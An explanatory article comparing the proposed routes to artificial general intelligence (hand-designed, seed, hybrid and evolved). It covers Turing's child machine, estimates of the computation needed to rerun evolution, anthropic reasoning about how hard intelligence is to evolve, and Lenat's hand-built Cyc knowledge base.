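# Evolved, Designed, Grown or Hybrid: The Proposed Routes to Artificial General Intelligence and Their Track Records

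## The four proposed routes to general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence system that performs almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. The four proposed routes to AGI differ in how the system would get its knowledge and ways of reasoning. In the designed route, people would write the knowledge and rules of reasoning by hand. In the grown route, they would write a small starting program that builds up the rest itself. The hybrid route would join different kinds of components into one system, and the evolved route would use a search that breeds candidate systems and keeps the better ones. Much of the disagreement over these routes already appears in a 1950 paper by the British mathematician Alan Turing.

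Bennett (2025), in *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, calls defining general intelligence by comparison with humans intuitive but anthropocentric and hard to quantify, and prefers to require a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. The choice of definition affects how the routes are judged. A machine programmed with a procedure for every task humans now perform would pass a test of performance but could fail a test of adaptation when given a new task. The comparison with humans has the practical advantage of assuming no theory of intelligence, so it can be applied to builders who hold very different theories.

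### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, wanted a machine that could pass for a person in written conversation. He thought that about 10⁹ binary digits of storage would be enough and that the main difficulty was programming. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working steadily at that rate for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". Working every day, they would write about 1.1 billion digits, which amounts to filling the whole store by hand, and Turing looked for a quicker method.

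Turing's alternative was to program a child's mind and then educate it. He argued that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped that the state at birth contained so little mechanism that it would be easy to program. He did not expect the first attempt to succeed, so an experimenter would build one child machine, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to that structure as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection.

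He expected the experimenter to be faster than evolution because an intelligent observer can judge a machine more directly, whereas survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage. The experimenter also need not wait for random mutations, since an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it.

Turing had little to support this forecast. He had taught one such machine a few things by rewards and punishments, but he conceded that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. His argument is also in tension with his remark, a few pages later, that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". If so, tracing the cause of a weakness becomes harder as the machine learns more, and the experimenter's second advantage over blind mutation shrinks.

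### The routes, and the separate question of the brain

Routes to AGI differ in who or what specifies the system's content and structure. On the hand-specified route, people write the knowledge and the reasoning rules, as Turing's sixty workers would have done and as the staff of Cyc, a large store of common-sense facts, actually did. On the seed route, designers write only a small starting program, or seed, from which the system builds the rest of its knowledge or code. The child machine is an early version of this idea. The name came later and appears in the title of *Bounded Seed-AGI*, a paper by Éric Nivel, Kristinn Thórisson, Bas Steunebrink and Jürgen Schmidhuber listed in the 2014 programme of the AGI Conference, a research meeting.

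A hybrid, or neuro-symbolic, system combines components that manipulate explicit symbols with neural networks that learn from examples. Bennett's simplest example is AlphaGo, which defeated the world champion at the board game Go. Its search procedure explores sequences of legal moves, and its neural networks estimate how likely those sequences are to win. Supporters of hybrids usually argue that the two kinds of component make up for each other's faults, and *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025) rates hybrids strong candidates for AGI for this reason. This argument is based on the design of hybrids, so it does not establish whether the parts will work well together. Bennett is sympathetic to hybrids but warns that they risk being ad hoc without a guiding theory.

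In the evolved route, people write a scoring rule and a way to vary candidates. An evolutionary algorithm then varies a population of them, scores them, and breeds from those it selects. The usual reason for thinking such a search can succeed is that natural evolution produced human intelligence without a designer.

A builder can take any of these routes with or without copying the brain. A biologically inspired method copies a feature of brains or of their development because nature uses it. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, surveyed 84 cognitive architectures, which are blueprints for a whole mind, and found both approaches even among those that work without explicit symbols. Some model biological neurons and aim to reproduce low-level brain processes accurately. Others use artificial neural networks, and their builders don't claim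 that these are biologically plausible. Soar, a long-running architecture, has a core of symbolic rules, but the AI researcher Ben Goertzel notes in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that its overall design closely follows human psychology and neuroscience. Evolutionary algorithms also imitate nature, but they imitate the process that made brains, and their products need not resemble brains.

### Symbolic methods, neural methods and evolutionary search

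A symbolic method computes over explicit, readable symbols and rules, as in logic, planning or program search. The boldest claim for it is Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's hypothesis that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action" (quoted in Dreyfus, 1991). Sufficiency means that people could organise a large enough symbol system to be generally intelligent. Necessity means that anything with general intelligence, including humans, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. The hand-specified route depends only on sufficiency.

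Turing's paper gives the example of a machine that has "Teacher says 'Do your homework now'" among its established facts, along with the rule that everything the teacher says is true. In modern terms, the rule is "for any X, if the teacher says X, then X." The program matches the rule against the fact, sets X to "Do your homework now", and adds that command to its established propositions. The machine is built to carry out any command with that status, so it starts the homework. A person can read every step and identify the rule responsible for the result. The difficulty, as Turing saw, is choosing among the very large number of steps the logic permits at each stage. Choosing well separates a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one.

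A neural method (also called sub-symbolic or connectionist) computes with a network of weighted connections, and training sets the weights. Training usually uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the network's error. The smallest possible network has one input x, one weight w and the output w × x. Suppose the weight starts at 1 and the training example pairs the input 2 with the correct output 6.

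- The network outputs 1 × 2 = 2, so the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16.
- The gradient, the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes, is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. The minus sign means that a larger weight would reduce the error.
- With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6.
- The output is now 5.2, and the squared error has fallen to 0.64.

Another update brings the weight to 2.92, close to the ideal value of 3, which no programmer specified. A large network repeats this calculation for all its weights over many examples.

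According to Kotseruba and Tsotsos, a symbolic architecture takes a great deal of work to stock with knowledge, but it functions fully once that work is done. A neural architecture is easier to design but does nothing useful until someone trains it. Its knowledge is spread across the network, so people cannot easily read it, and later training may damage what it learned before.

Gradient descent does something close to what Turing wanted his experimenter to do, since it calculates which change would help instead of trying changes at random. But in its ordinary form it adjusts only the weights of a structure someone has already chosen, and it needs an error that varies smoothly with those weights.

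An evolutionary algorithm does without the gradient. It needs only a fitness function, the score by which it compares candidates. Take four strings of six bits and let fitness be the number of ones:

| String | Fitness | What happens to it | Mutated copy | Copy's fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 010010 | 2 | dropped | – | – |
| 110100 | 3 | kept | 110101 | 4 |
| 000100 | 1 | dropped | – | – |
| 011001 | 3 | kept | 001001 | 2 |

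Selection keeps the two best strings, and each leaves one copy with a single randomly chosen bit flipped. One flip raises the score and the other lowers it, but the new population of two parents and two copies has a best score of 4, up from 3, and an average of 3, up from 2.25. The next round of selection will discard the worse copy. Many evolutionary algorithms also use crossover, which splices parts of two parents together. The bits to flip are chosen at random, without a gradient, so the method also works on computer programs or robot bodies, for which no gradient may exist, but much of the effort goes to candidates that turn out worse.

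### A question for sorting real systems

Researchers do not apply the labels "symbolic", "neural" and "hybrid" consistently. Of the 84 architectures that Kotseruba and Tsotsos examined, only 34 had labels from their own creators. Some surveys list Soar and ACT-R, the two best-known architectures, as symbolic, while another lists them as hybrid. Even a single mechanism, choosing an action by probabilities, counts as symbolic in the literature on one architecture and sub-symbolic in the literature on another.

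A more informative question is which parts of a system people wrote, which parts the system learned, and which parts a search found. Learning and search overlap, since Turing himself described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher. A workable convention is to call a part learned if the system adjusts it step by step from data or experience, and found by search if a procedure generates alternatives, scores them and keeps the best. The question concerns where each part came from, so AlphaGo's search procedure counts as written by people, even though AlphaGo uses it to search through moves while it plays.

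An ordinary neural network that tells photographs of cats from photographs of dogs combines design, learning and search. People wrote the layout of its layers and connections, the measure of error and the gradient descent procedure, and they labelled the training photographs. The network learned its weights. Engineers often find the step size and the number of layers by search, training several versions with different settings and keeping the one that does best on photographs it has not seen. This is much like one round of selection among the bit strings.

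So even this simple system mixes the routes. An advocate of seeds could call the untrained network a seed, because a short program acquires a large body of knowledge. Someone who favours hand-specification could point to the layout and the labels. Advocates of different routes could make similar claims about most real systems, and especially about large language models, the text-predicting networks behind current chatbots. The routes are better understood as differing in how much of the final competence came from human authorship, learning and search.

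### Goertzel's classification

A better-known scheme, from Goertzel's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), instead divides AGI designs into symbolic, emergentist, hybrid and universalist classes. *Generative AI vs. AGI* explains all four and credits the first three to a 2008 survey by Włodzisław Duch. Symbolic designs follow Newell and Simon. Emergentist designs are meant to produce abstract reasoning from lower-level processes, which may or may not imitate neurons. Hybrid designs combine symbolic and emergentist subsystems.

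Universalist designs begin with an algorithm that would be enormously intelligent if it had unrealistic amounts of computing power, which researchers then try to scale down to a practical size. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, takes the principle that the shortest program able to produce a sequence best predicts how the sequence will continue, and extends it to choosing actions. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine proves theorems about which actions, internal or external, will best earn reward. *Generative AI vs. AGI* acknowledges that this work is still far from producing a practical AGI design.

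These classes describe how a finished system represents and processes information, while the four routes describe how it was produced. Evolutionary algorithms therefore fall mostly in the emergentist class with neural networks, although selection and gradient descent produce systems in quite different ways. An older list of eight categories, by Pennachin and Goertzel in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, separated "evolutionary" from "neural net-based". The seed route has no class in Goertzel's scheme, since a seed may be symbolic, neural or both. The universalist class has no matching route because it is a theory of what an ideal agent would compute and leaves open who or what would produce a version that can run. Goertzel's scheme is more useful for asking what a system can represent and whether people can read it, while the routes are more useful for asking what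 a project would need more of to reach AGI, whether authors, training data or rounds of selection.

### What can count as a track record

A working system is the plainest evidence for a route, because it proves that the method can do a particular hard task. It is much weaker evidence that the method can lead to general intelligence. Symbolic search beat the world chess champion in the 1990s, but its mastery of chess did not carry over to other tasks. In a mixed system, it may also be unclear which component produced the result. Failure is no more reliable as evidence, because a route that has not yet succeeded may simply have lacked hardware, data or money. Goertzel wrote in 2015 that no one had shown how to achieve abstract reasoning or complex language processing by purely sub-symbolic means. Eight years later he withdrew part of the claim, because language models had become good at complex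 language processing.

Shared tests put different routes on one scale, so they allow comparisons that scattered successes do not. But Goertzel concluded in 2014 that measures of partial progress towards human-level AGI are controversial, even though human-level AGI itself may be fairly easy to recognise (his examples include a robot that can graduate from university). Until someone builds an AGI, any comparison of routes relies on such measures. Developers can also tune a system to a test, and a score reflects their budget as well as their method. Bennett's more basic objection is that a score is never a property of the software alone. He writes success as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ the hardware that runs it and f₃ the environment, including the people who judge the result. Changing the hardware or environment can therefore change the verdict while the software stays the same.

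Human brains show that physical matter can support general intelligence, and their history shows that evolution can produce it without a designer. Neither fact shows that engineers would have the resources to repeat the process, or that a machine must resemble a brain to match one. The evidence also comes from a single known success, and no one would be here to cite it if evolution had failed to produce general intelligence on Earth.

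## What natural evolution shows about building intelligence

Some philosophers and technologists argue that because evolution produced human intelligence, engineers can too. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible long before people built aircraft. The philosopher David Chalmers argued more formally that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, and that if evolution can do this, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) separated two arguments that this reasoning combines: that evolution is evidence about how hard the problem is, and that engineers could run evolution again on a computer.

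### Two arguments from evolution

The argument from problem difficulty has four premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then producing it is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is non-hard for evolutionary processes, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably succeed before too long.

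Shulman and Bostrom use "non-hard" to mean that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, so that human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life. In their contrasting scenario, Hard Intelligence, no such path exists, and human-level intelligence develops on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, through extraordinary luck. They accept premise 1 and will grant premise 4, so the argument depends on premises 2 and 3.

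The case for premise 3 is that evolution sets an upper bound on the effort needed. If random mutation and selection can produce a feature, people who search with theory, planning and foresight should need less effort. Shulman's lecture slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, list fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as relatively hard for evolution and relatively easy for modern civilisation. Shulman concedes that the speed-up may vary from problem to problem, and it could be small for intelligence. Confidence in engineers therefore needs support from something other than evolution. The evolutionary argument can persuade only people whose confidence in engineers is moderate, because anyone with enough confidence would already expect engineers to solve even the problems that defeat evolution.

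The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps premises 1 and 2 but replaces the appeal to human cleverness with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, as much selection as our ancestors went through. Engineers could then get results comparable to evolution's by running the same kind of search. This argument supports the evolved route specifically, and whether it succeeds depends on how much computation the search would take.

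### How much computation a rerun would take

Engineers could skip much of evolution. The molecules that supply cells with energy may account for a large part of all the selection on Earth, but computers run on electricity and don't need them. Shulman and Bostrom therefore counted only the time since nervous systems appeared, rounded up to a billion years. They also counted neurons instead of animals, because scoring candidates usually takes the most computation in an evolutionary algorithm, and scoring a candidate for intelligence would plausibly require letting its brain develop, learn and think.

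Their count starts with the world's 10¹⁹ insects. If each had the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, insects would have 10²⁴ neurons in total. That figure is generous, since many small insects have only a few thousand neurons. Multiplying it by ten to include birds, reptiles, mammals and small aquatic animals gives 10²⁵ neurons alive at any one time. Humans hardly affect the total, because all the human brains of pre-agricultural times together held fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons.

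Fitting a billion years into a one-year run means going 10⁹ times faster than nature. The computer must therefore handle the equivalent of 10²⁵ × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ neurons running at normal speed. The speed it needs, in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), depends on how much detail each simulated neuron has:

| Kind of neuron model | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract models of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
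| Extremely simple single neurons | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Electrically realistic (Hodgkin-Huxley) | 1.2 million | about 10⁴⁰ |
| Detailed models with many compartments | about 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | about 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The top of the range matches their inputs, but the bottom looks like an error. Their least demanding models need about one operation per neuron per second, which gives 10³⁴ FLOPS. Getting 10³¹ would require a thousandth of an operation per neuron per second.

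The correction strengthens their conclusion that a century of Moore's law, the long trend of exponential growth in computing power, would not close the gap. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer, Japan's K computer, ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster every 6.7 years. A century at that rate brings about fifteen tenfold increases, which is roughly enough to reach 10³¹, the low end they printed, but falls short of 10³⁴ by a factor of a thousand.

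### Cotra's evolution anchor and current training runs

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a simpler estimate in a 2020 report. She wanted to know when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Her report used six biological comparisons, or anchors, for the computation required, and one of them was evolution. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out her inputs:

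- Neurons have existed for about a billion years, which she rounded to 10¹⁶ seconds.
- The average ancestor had a brain like that of a nematode, a tiny worm, and performed about 10⁴ operations per second.
- About 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time, so together they performed 10²⁵ operations per second.

Multiplying 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁵ operations per second gives 10⁴¹ FLOP (total operations, unlike FLOPS, which measures speed). Converted to FLOP at about 3 × 10⁷ seconds per year, the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range is about 3 × 10⁴¹. This agreement offers limited reassurance because it holds only for the most abstract neuron models. The most detailed ones would make the total 10¹⁰ times larger.

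The largest training run with a published estimate is that of Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, puts it at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though developers may have made larger runs since without publishing the figures. Cotra's anchor is 2 × 10¹⁴ times as large. Epoch also finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate the gap closes in

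log(2 × 10¹⁴) ÷ log(5) ≈ 20.5 years,

or around the end of 2045. Epoch's uncertainty about the rate, from fourfold to sixfold, changes the answer to between 18 and 24 years.

It's doubtful that growth could continue at this pace for so long. Part of it comes from higher spending. Epoch AI reports that training costs grow 3.5-fold each year, which would multiply them more than a hundred billion times over 20.5 years. A training run that costs $100 million would then cost over $10 quintillion, roughly a hundred thousand times the world's annual output. Epoch expects the trends to last through 2030. It also notes that longer training runs have supplied about a third of the increase since 2018, and that growth could slow after 2027 if developers stop lengthening them. If fivefold growth lasted until the end of 2030 and then fell to the hardware rate that Shulman and Bostrom used, the remaining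 ten and a half orders of magnitude would take another 70 years.

Better algorithms could shorten the wait by getting more out of each operation. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's report, cites annual growth of 3.6-fold in computation and threefold in algorithmic efficiency. Combined growth of 10.7-fold a year would close the gap in about 14 years. But those efficiency gains come from training neural networks, and there is little reason to assume they would carry over to breeding simulated animals.

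Cotra did not expect anyone to train AI this way. She gave the anchor a weight of 10% and treated it as a soft upper limit because she thought human designs and training methods should be at least as efficient as natural selection. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, calls the evolution analysis "very conservative" because machine learning can progress much faster than natural trial and error. Used this way, the number is part of the argument from problem difficulty, as an estimate of how much computation should be more than enough, provided that someone finds a method at least as good as evolution's.

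### What could raise or lower the estimate

Cotra's figure covers only the activity of neurons. The forecaster Nuño Sempere objected that neurons respond to an environment, so a rerun of evolution would also have to simulate the world around the animals. As examples of how much computation that might take, he pointed to the computer game Minecraft, which needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOPS, and to simulations of the Earth's atmosphere. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running either kind of hardware for a billion years would add between 5 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is negligible next to 10⁴¹.

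That calculation covers only one simulated world, however, which 10²¹ animals would have to share. If every ten-metre square of the Earth's surface had its own computer capable of running Minecraft, simulating the environment would require about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPS. That is a quarter of what Cotra allows for neurons, so her estimate would hardly change. But if every nematode had its own computer, the total would reach 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, fifty million times the anchor. The size of Sempere's correction therefore depends on how much detail the world needs in its response to each animal, which nobody knows.

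Others have tried to estimate the computation for the whole planet. A blogger who writes as Meandering Moose assumed one operation per second for every atom in 10¹⁰ people, multiplied by a million to cover other life and the environment, and arrived at 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt consider one operation per atom per second much too low and the factor of a million arbitrary. The forecaster Ege Erdil started instead from the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun and the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information. After rough deductions for the inefficiency of real organisms, he reached 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical minimum with the rate at which human brains or bodies turn energy into computation, and got 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, slightly below Cotra's estimate. Neither energy method sets an upper limit on the computation needed to rerun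 evolution, because simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process itself.

Jennifer Lin, another of Cotra's critics, adds that simulated brains need simulated bodies to connect them to the world, and that the search needs a range of possible brain designs as rich as the one evolution explored. Researchers do not know how to specify that range. The second requirement is more troubling than the computation needed to simulate an environment, because a faster computer does not help if the search leaves out the right designs.

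All these corrections assume that the rerun should resemble nature, which Shulman and Bostrom doubt. They think an artificial environment built to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of the ancestral one, and a test of competence could be far cheaper than simulating an animal's whole life. They also list ways in which natural selection wastes effort if intelligence is the goal:

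- Selection favours whatever helps organisms reproduce. Intelligence costs energy and slows maturation, and in a deadly environment an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning.
- Much selection goes into other traits, such as the endless contest between parasites and immune systems.
- Populations get stuck at designs that no small change can improve, where an engineer would notice the problem and change the tests or the search.
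- The same lethal mutations keep recurring, and selection makes no use of similarities between the effects of different mutations.

An engineer could avoid most of this fairly easily. Shulman and Bostrom could find no basis for estimating the savings, though, and wrote that they might come to "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". Applying those savings to Cotra's anchor, and setting the larger estimates beside them, gives these waiting times:

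| Assumption | FLOP required | Years from Grok 4 at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor, 25 orders of magnitude saved | 10¹⁶ | already passed |
| Anchor, 10 orders saved | 10³¹ | 6 |
| Anchor, 5 orders saved | 10³⁶ | 13 |
| Cotra's anchor | 10⁴¹ | 20 |
| Erdil's energy estimate | 10⁴⁵ | 26 |
| Every atom simulated | 10⁶⁰ | 48 |

The top row describes one second of work by the K computer. If efficient search saved more than 14.3 orders of magnitude, the computation used to train Grok 4 would already have been enough to evolve a human-level mind. The right-hand column should count for little as a forecast, as the bottom row shows. Fivefold yearly growth for 48 years would supply enough computation to track every atom, but no economy could pay for it. The argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on large savings, and evolution provides no evidence of their size.

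### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Both arguments need premise 2, that human-level intelligence is non-hard for evolution. Our own existence doesn't establish this, because of an observation selection effect: any species able to ask the question lives on a planet where evolution succeeded, whether that happens on most planets with life or on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. If the odds are that low, a faithful simulation of evolution would have to cover a vast number of planets to produce such intelligence reliably.

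The strength of the objection depends on how observers should reason from their own existence, which is unsettled. Shulman and Bostrom introduce the question with an example they call God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people, each alone in a numbered room, and on tails he creates a thousand. One of these people knows the set-up and discovers that her room number is between 1 and 10. How likely should she think it is that the coin fell heads?

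Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), she reasons as if she were a random sample from all the observers in her reference class, here everyone God created. Before she sees her room number, heads and tails are equally likely. Heads guarantees a number from 1 to 10, while tails gives her only a 10 in 1,000 chance of a number in that range. Once she sees that her number is in the range, heads is 100 times as likely as tails, so her probability for heads becomes 100/101.

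Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), her existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so before she sees her room number she considers tails a hundred times as likely as heads. The room number then favours heads by the same factor. The two effects cancel, so she assigns heads a probability of one half.

The case of evolution resembles the stage before she learns her room number, when she knows only that she exists. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, then under SSA our existence does not help to decide between non-hard and Hard Intelligence, because on either hypothesis every member of that class comes from a planet where evolution succeeded. Under SIA, non-hard intelligence predicts about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us, so our existence raises its odds relative to Hard Intelligence by the same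 factor. Even if all other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts SIA should still bet heavily against it.

SIA would let us keep premise 2 with almost no biological evidence. Shulman and Bostrom point out, however, that intelligence arose late on Earth and that astronomers see no sign of other civilisations, so SIA favours only evolution easy enough to make observers in our situation common, not the easiest evolution imaginable. They also report that many people distrust SIA because it requires anyone who gives any positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us to become certain of it. A premise about animal brains is poorly supported if it depends on a principle that settles the size of the universe without any observation. The biological evidence matters more to those who reject SIA.

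### Octopuses, crows and the timing of evolution

Under SSA, some facts about evolution still count as evidence. Bats' echolocation is an example, since humans could have evolved without it. Finding it on Earth multiplies by 100 the odds that it appears on all planets with observers like us rather than on 1% of them. Innovations that our own ancestors needed do not provide such evidence. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) makes the same distinction, arguing that we can make the case that an evolutionary step was probable only if it happened outside our ancestral line. It gives the octopus as an example of where to look for such steps.

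The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large central nervous systems, memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and ravens, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools in the wild, and a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to retrieve a bucket of food without training. Elephants, which separated about 100 million years ago, also use tools and appear to have some sense of number. This is *convergent evolution*, in which lineages independently develop the same ability. The selection effect does not require this convergence, which therefore counts against the idea that learning, memory and tool use are extraordinarily hard to evolve from a simple nervous system.

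The evidence doesn't show how hard it was to evolve these animals' common ancestor, or to get from such animals to human-level intelligence. They all inherited neurons from that ancestor, and nervous systems evolved only once in Earth's history, so neurons may have taken great luck. The ancestor may also have had some less visible advantage. Eyes evolved in many lineages, for instance, but all use light-sensitive proteins already present in the common ancestor. Only our lineage reached human-level intelligence, and an octopus brain may work in a way that cannot be extended that far. Shulman's slides reduce the possibilities to three: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily from such animals, it is a separate hard step beyond them, or their common ancestor had an unusually extensible brain design by luck.

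Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, argues that human-like intelligence is not a convergent feature of evolution. He mocks the opposite view as the "Planet of the Apes" hypothesis, after the film in which other apes take over the intelligence niche once humans vacate it. Clever octopuses do not contradict his conclusion, because he means the intelligence needed to build radio telescopes. But the absence of a second such species is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first species to reach human-level intelligence may usually prevent a second, even if such intelligence evolves easily. Humans occupied the niche of dominant tool-user and caused mass extinctions, including those of all other hominids.

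Biologists also disagree about much earlier steps. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021) contrasts the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, who considers human-like intelligence a probable outcome of evolution, with the biochemist Nick Lane. Lane argues that complex life depended on an extremely unlikely merger of two simple cells, without which genomes could not have grown large enough to support it. If Lane is right, premise 2 is false as stated, since most planets with life would never produce intelligence. Engineers could still succeed, because they do not have to repeat the merger. The argument from problem difficulty requires only the weaker premise that the steps relevant to *designing* a mind were not extraordinarily lucky. Most of those steps probably came after the first nervous systems, in the period for which convergence provides evidence.

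The timing of evolution gives a further check. A step is hard if its expected waiting time is longer than a planet stays habitable. If n hard steps must happen in order, the chance of completing them by time t grows roughly as tⁿ, so among planets that complete them within a habitable period T, about (t/T)ⁿ finish by time t. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years into a habitable period of perhaps 5.6 billion. With seven hard steps, about 22% of successful planets would finish as early as Earth did, (4.5/5.6)⁷, which is close to the 21% that the economist Robin Hanson calculated. With twenty steps the share falls to about 1%, and with a hundred, to about three in ten billion.

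So evolution could have taken a few enormously lucky steps, but very probably not hundreds. The model also implies, with high confidence, that at most one hard step has occurred since humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor six million years ago. The physicist Brandon Carter, by contrast, used timing to argue that intelligence is hard to evolve, because a first civilisation arriving as late as ours would be unusual if intelligence typically evolved in much less than four billion years. Shulman's slides give a probable range of zero to seven hard steps.

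Using Hanson's model, Erdil estimates that accounting for this luck could raise Cotra's anchor by up to six orders of magnitude, to 10⁴⁷ FLOP. That would lengthen the 20-year wait at fivefold growth to 29 years. He also argues that no increase is necessary if the abilities relevant to general intelligence all appeared within the last ten million years, since hard steps in the model are about 300 million years apart. This second argument depends on the doubtful assumption that the evolution of neurons and early brain designs involved no hard steps.

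### Which route the argument supports

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument", and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still cites this conclusion in its review of forecasting methods. The conclusion applies only to premise 2, which gets strong support under SIA and "perhaps moderate support" under SSA. It does not reduce the uncertainty about premise 3, which concerns engineers, or about the hardware claim.

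Only the argument from evolutionary algorithms favours a particular route. Natural evolution is known to have produced intelligence at least once, but a faithful rerun would take too much computation to be practical. An engineer can reduce the computation with abstract environments, smaller populations and purpose-built tests, but each change makes the search less like the process that worked. Once the search is practical, evolution's success may be little evidence that it will work. The computer scientist Jeff Clune faces the same trade-off when he cites evolution as an existence proof for a more heavily engineered search.

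The argument from problem difficulty doesn't single out a route, and Shulman and Bostrom say explicitly that evolution need not be the only way or the easiest. But the argument supports some routes more than others. If intelligence is non-hard in the sense that small improvements lead all the way from simple nervous systems to human brains, that is encouraging for methods that make small, scored improvements, including gradient descent and evolutionary algorithms. The argument could also support building a seed, since human evolution produced infants that must learn nearly everything they later know, much like Turing's child machine. It supports the hand-specified route least, because natural selection built minds without anyone specifying their contents, and its success is therefore no evidence that people could specify them.

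## Cyc: common sense written by hand

Cyc combines a large store of everyday knowledge, which people have written in a logical language, with programs that draw conclusions from it. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began the project in 1984 and led it until he died in 2023. Cyc's staff have put in about 2,000 person-years of work, while Turing's estimate implies that writing a mind by hand would take 3,000.

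### Why Lenat chose to write the knowledge by hand

Lenat's two earlier programs were meant to make discoveries by themselves. AM, from 1976, started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. One rule was to generalise any concept with very few examples. AM arrived at the prime numbers, then moved on to trivial arithmetic and stopped. Its successor, Eurisko, could also invent new rules of thumb. Its fleet designs won a national tournament of the space game Traveller in 1981 and 1982, although Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win. Eurisko also ran out of useful rules.

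Lenat decided that both programs had stalled because they started with too little knowledge. He thought people keep having ideas because they can borrow from a huge stock of unrelated knowledge, as when a doctor plans to encircle an infection the way an army encircles an enemy. He told WIRED (*CYC-O*, 1994) that in about 1983 he noticed almost every subfield of AI hitting "the same brick wall", the lack of common sense.

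He also argued that a program can't pick up common sense from text, because writers leave out facts that every reader already knows, and that it can't understand the text without those facts. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet," readers know that "its" refers to the horse, because horses have heads and barns don't. If "roof" replaces "head", "its" refers to the barn. Lenat (1995) gave other examples of such facts, including that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

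Lenat therefore planned three stages. Staff would first enter common sense by hand, which he compared to priming a pump. Once Cyc had enough common sense, it would learn by reading, with less and less help. When it had caught up with human knowledge, it would run its own experiments.

### How Cyc reaches a conclusion

In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of purely neural AI, work through a small example. A person sees their daughter take her first step, and the question is whether the person is smiling.

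The situation goes into logic as a set of statements about a person p, a daughter d and an event e: p sees e, e is an act of walking, d performs it, and d has never walked before. Six rules of thumb connect this to the question:

- A person's daughter is one of their children.
- People love their children.
- Someone who sees an event knows what is happening and who is doing it.
- Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment.
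- Learning that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
- When something makes you happy, you smile.

The second rule, for example, becomes

(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y)),

where ∀ stands for "for every", ∧ for "and", and ⇒ for "implies". The program assumes the opposite of what it wants to show, that p is *not* smiling, and combines statements until it finds a contradiction. The first two rules and the situation give "p loves d". The next two establish that p knows d has accomplished something significant. The fifth then makes p happy and the sixth makes p smile, which contradicts the assumption. The program drops the assumption and answers yes, and the chain of steps doubles as its explanation.

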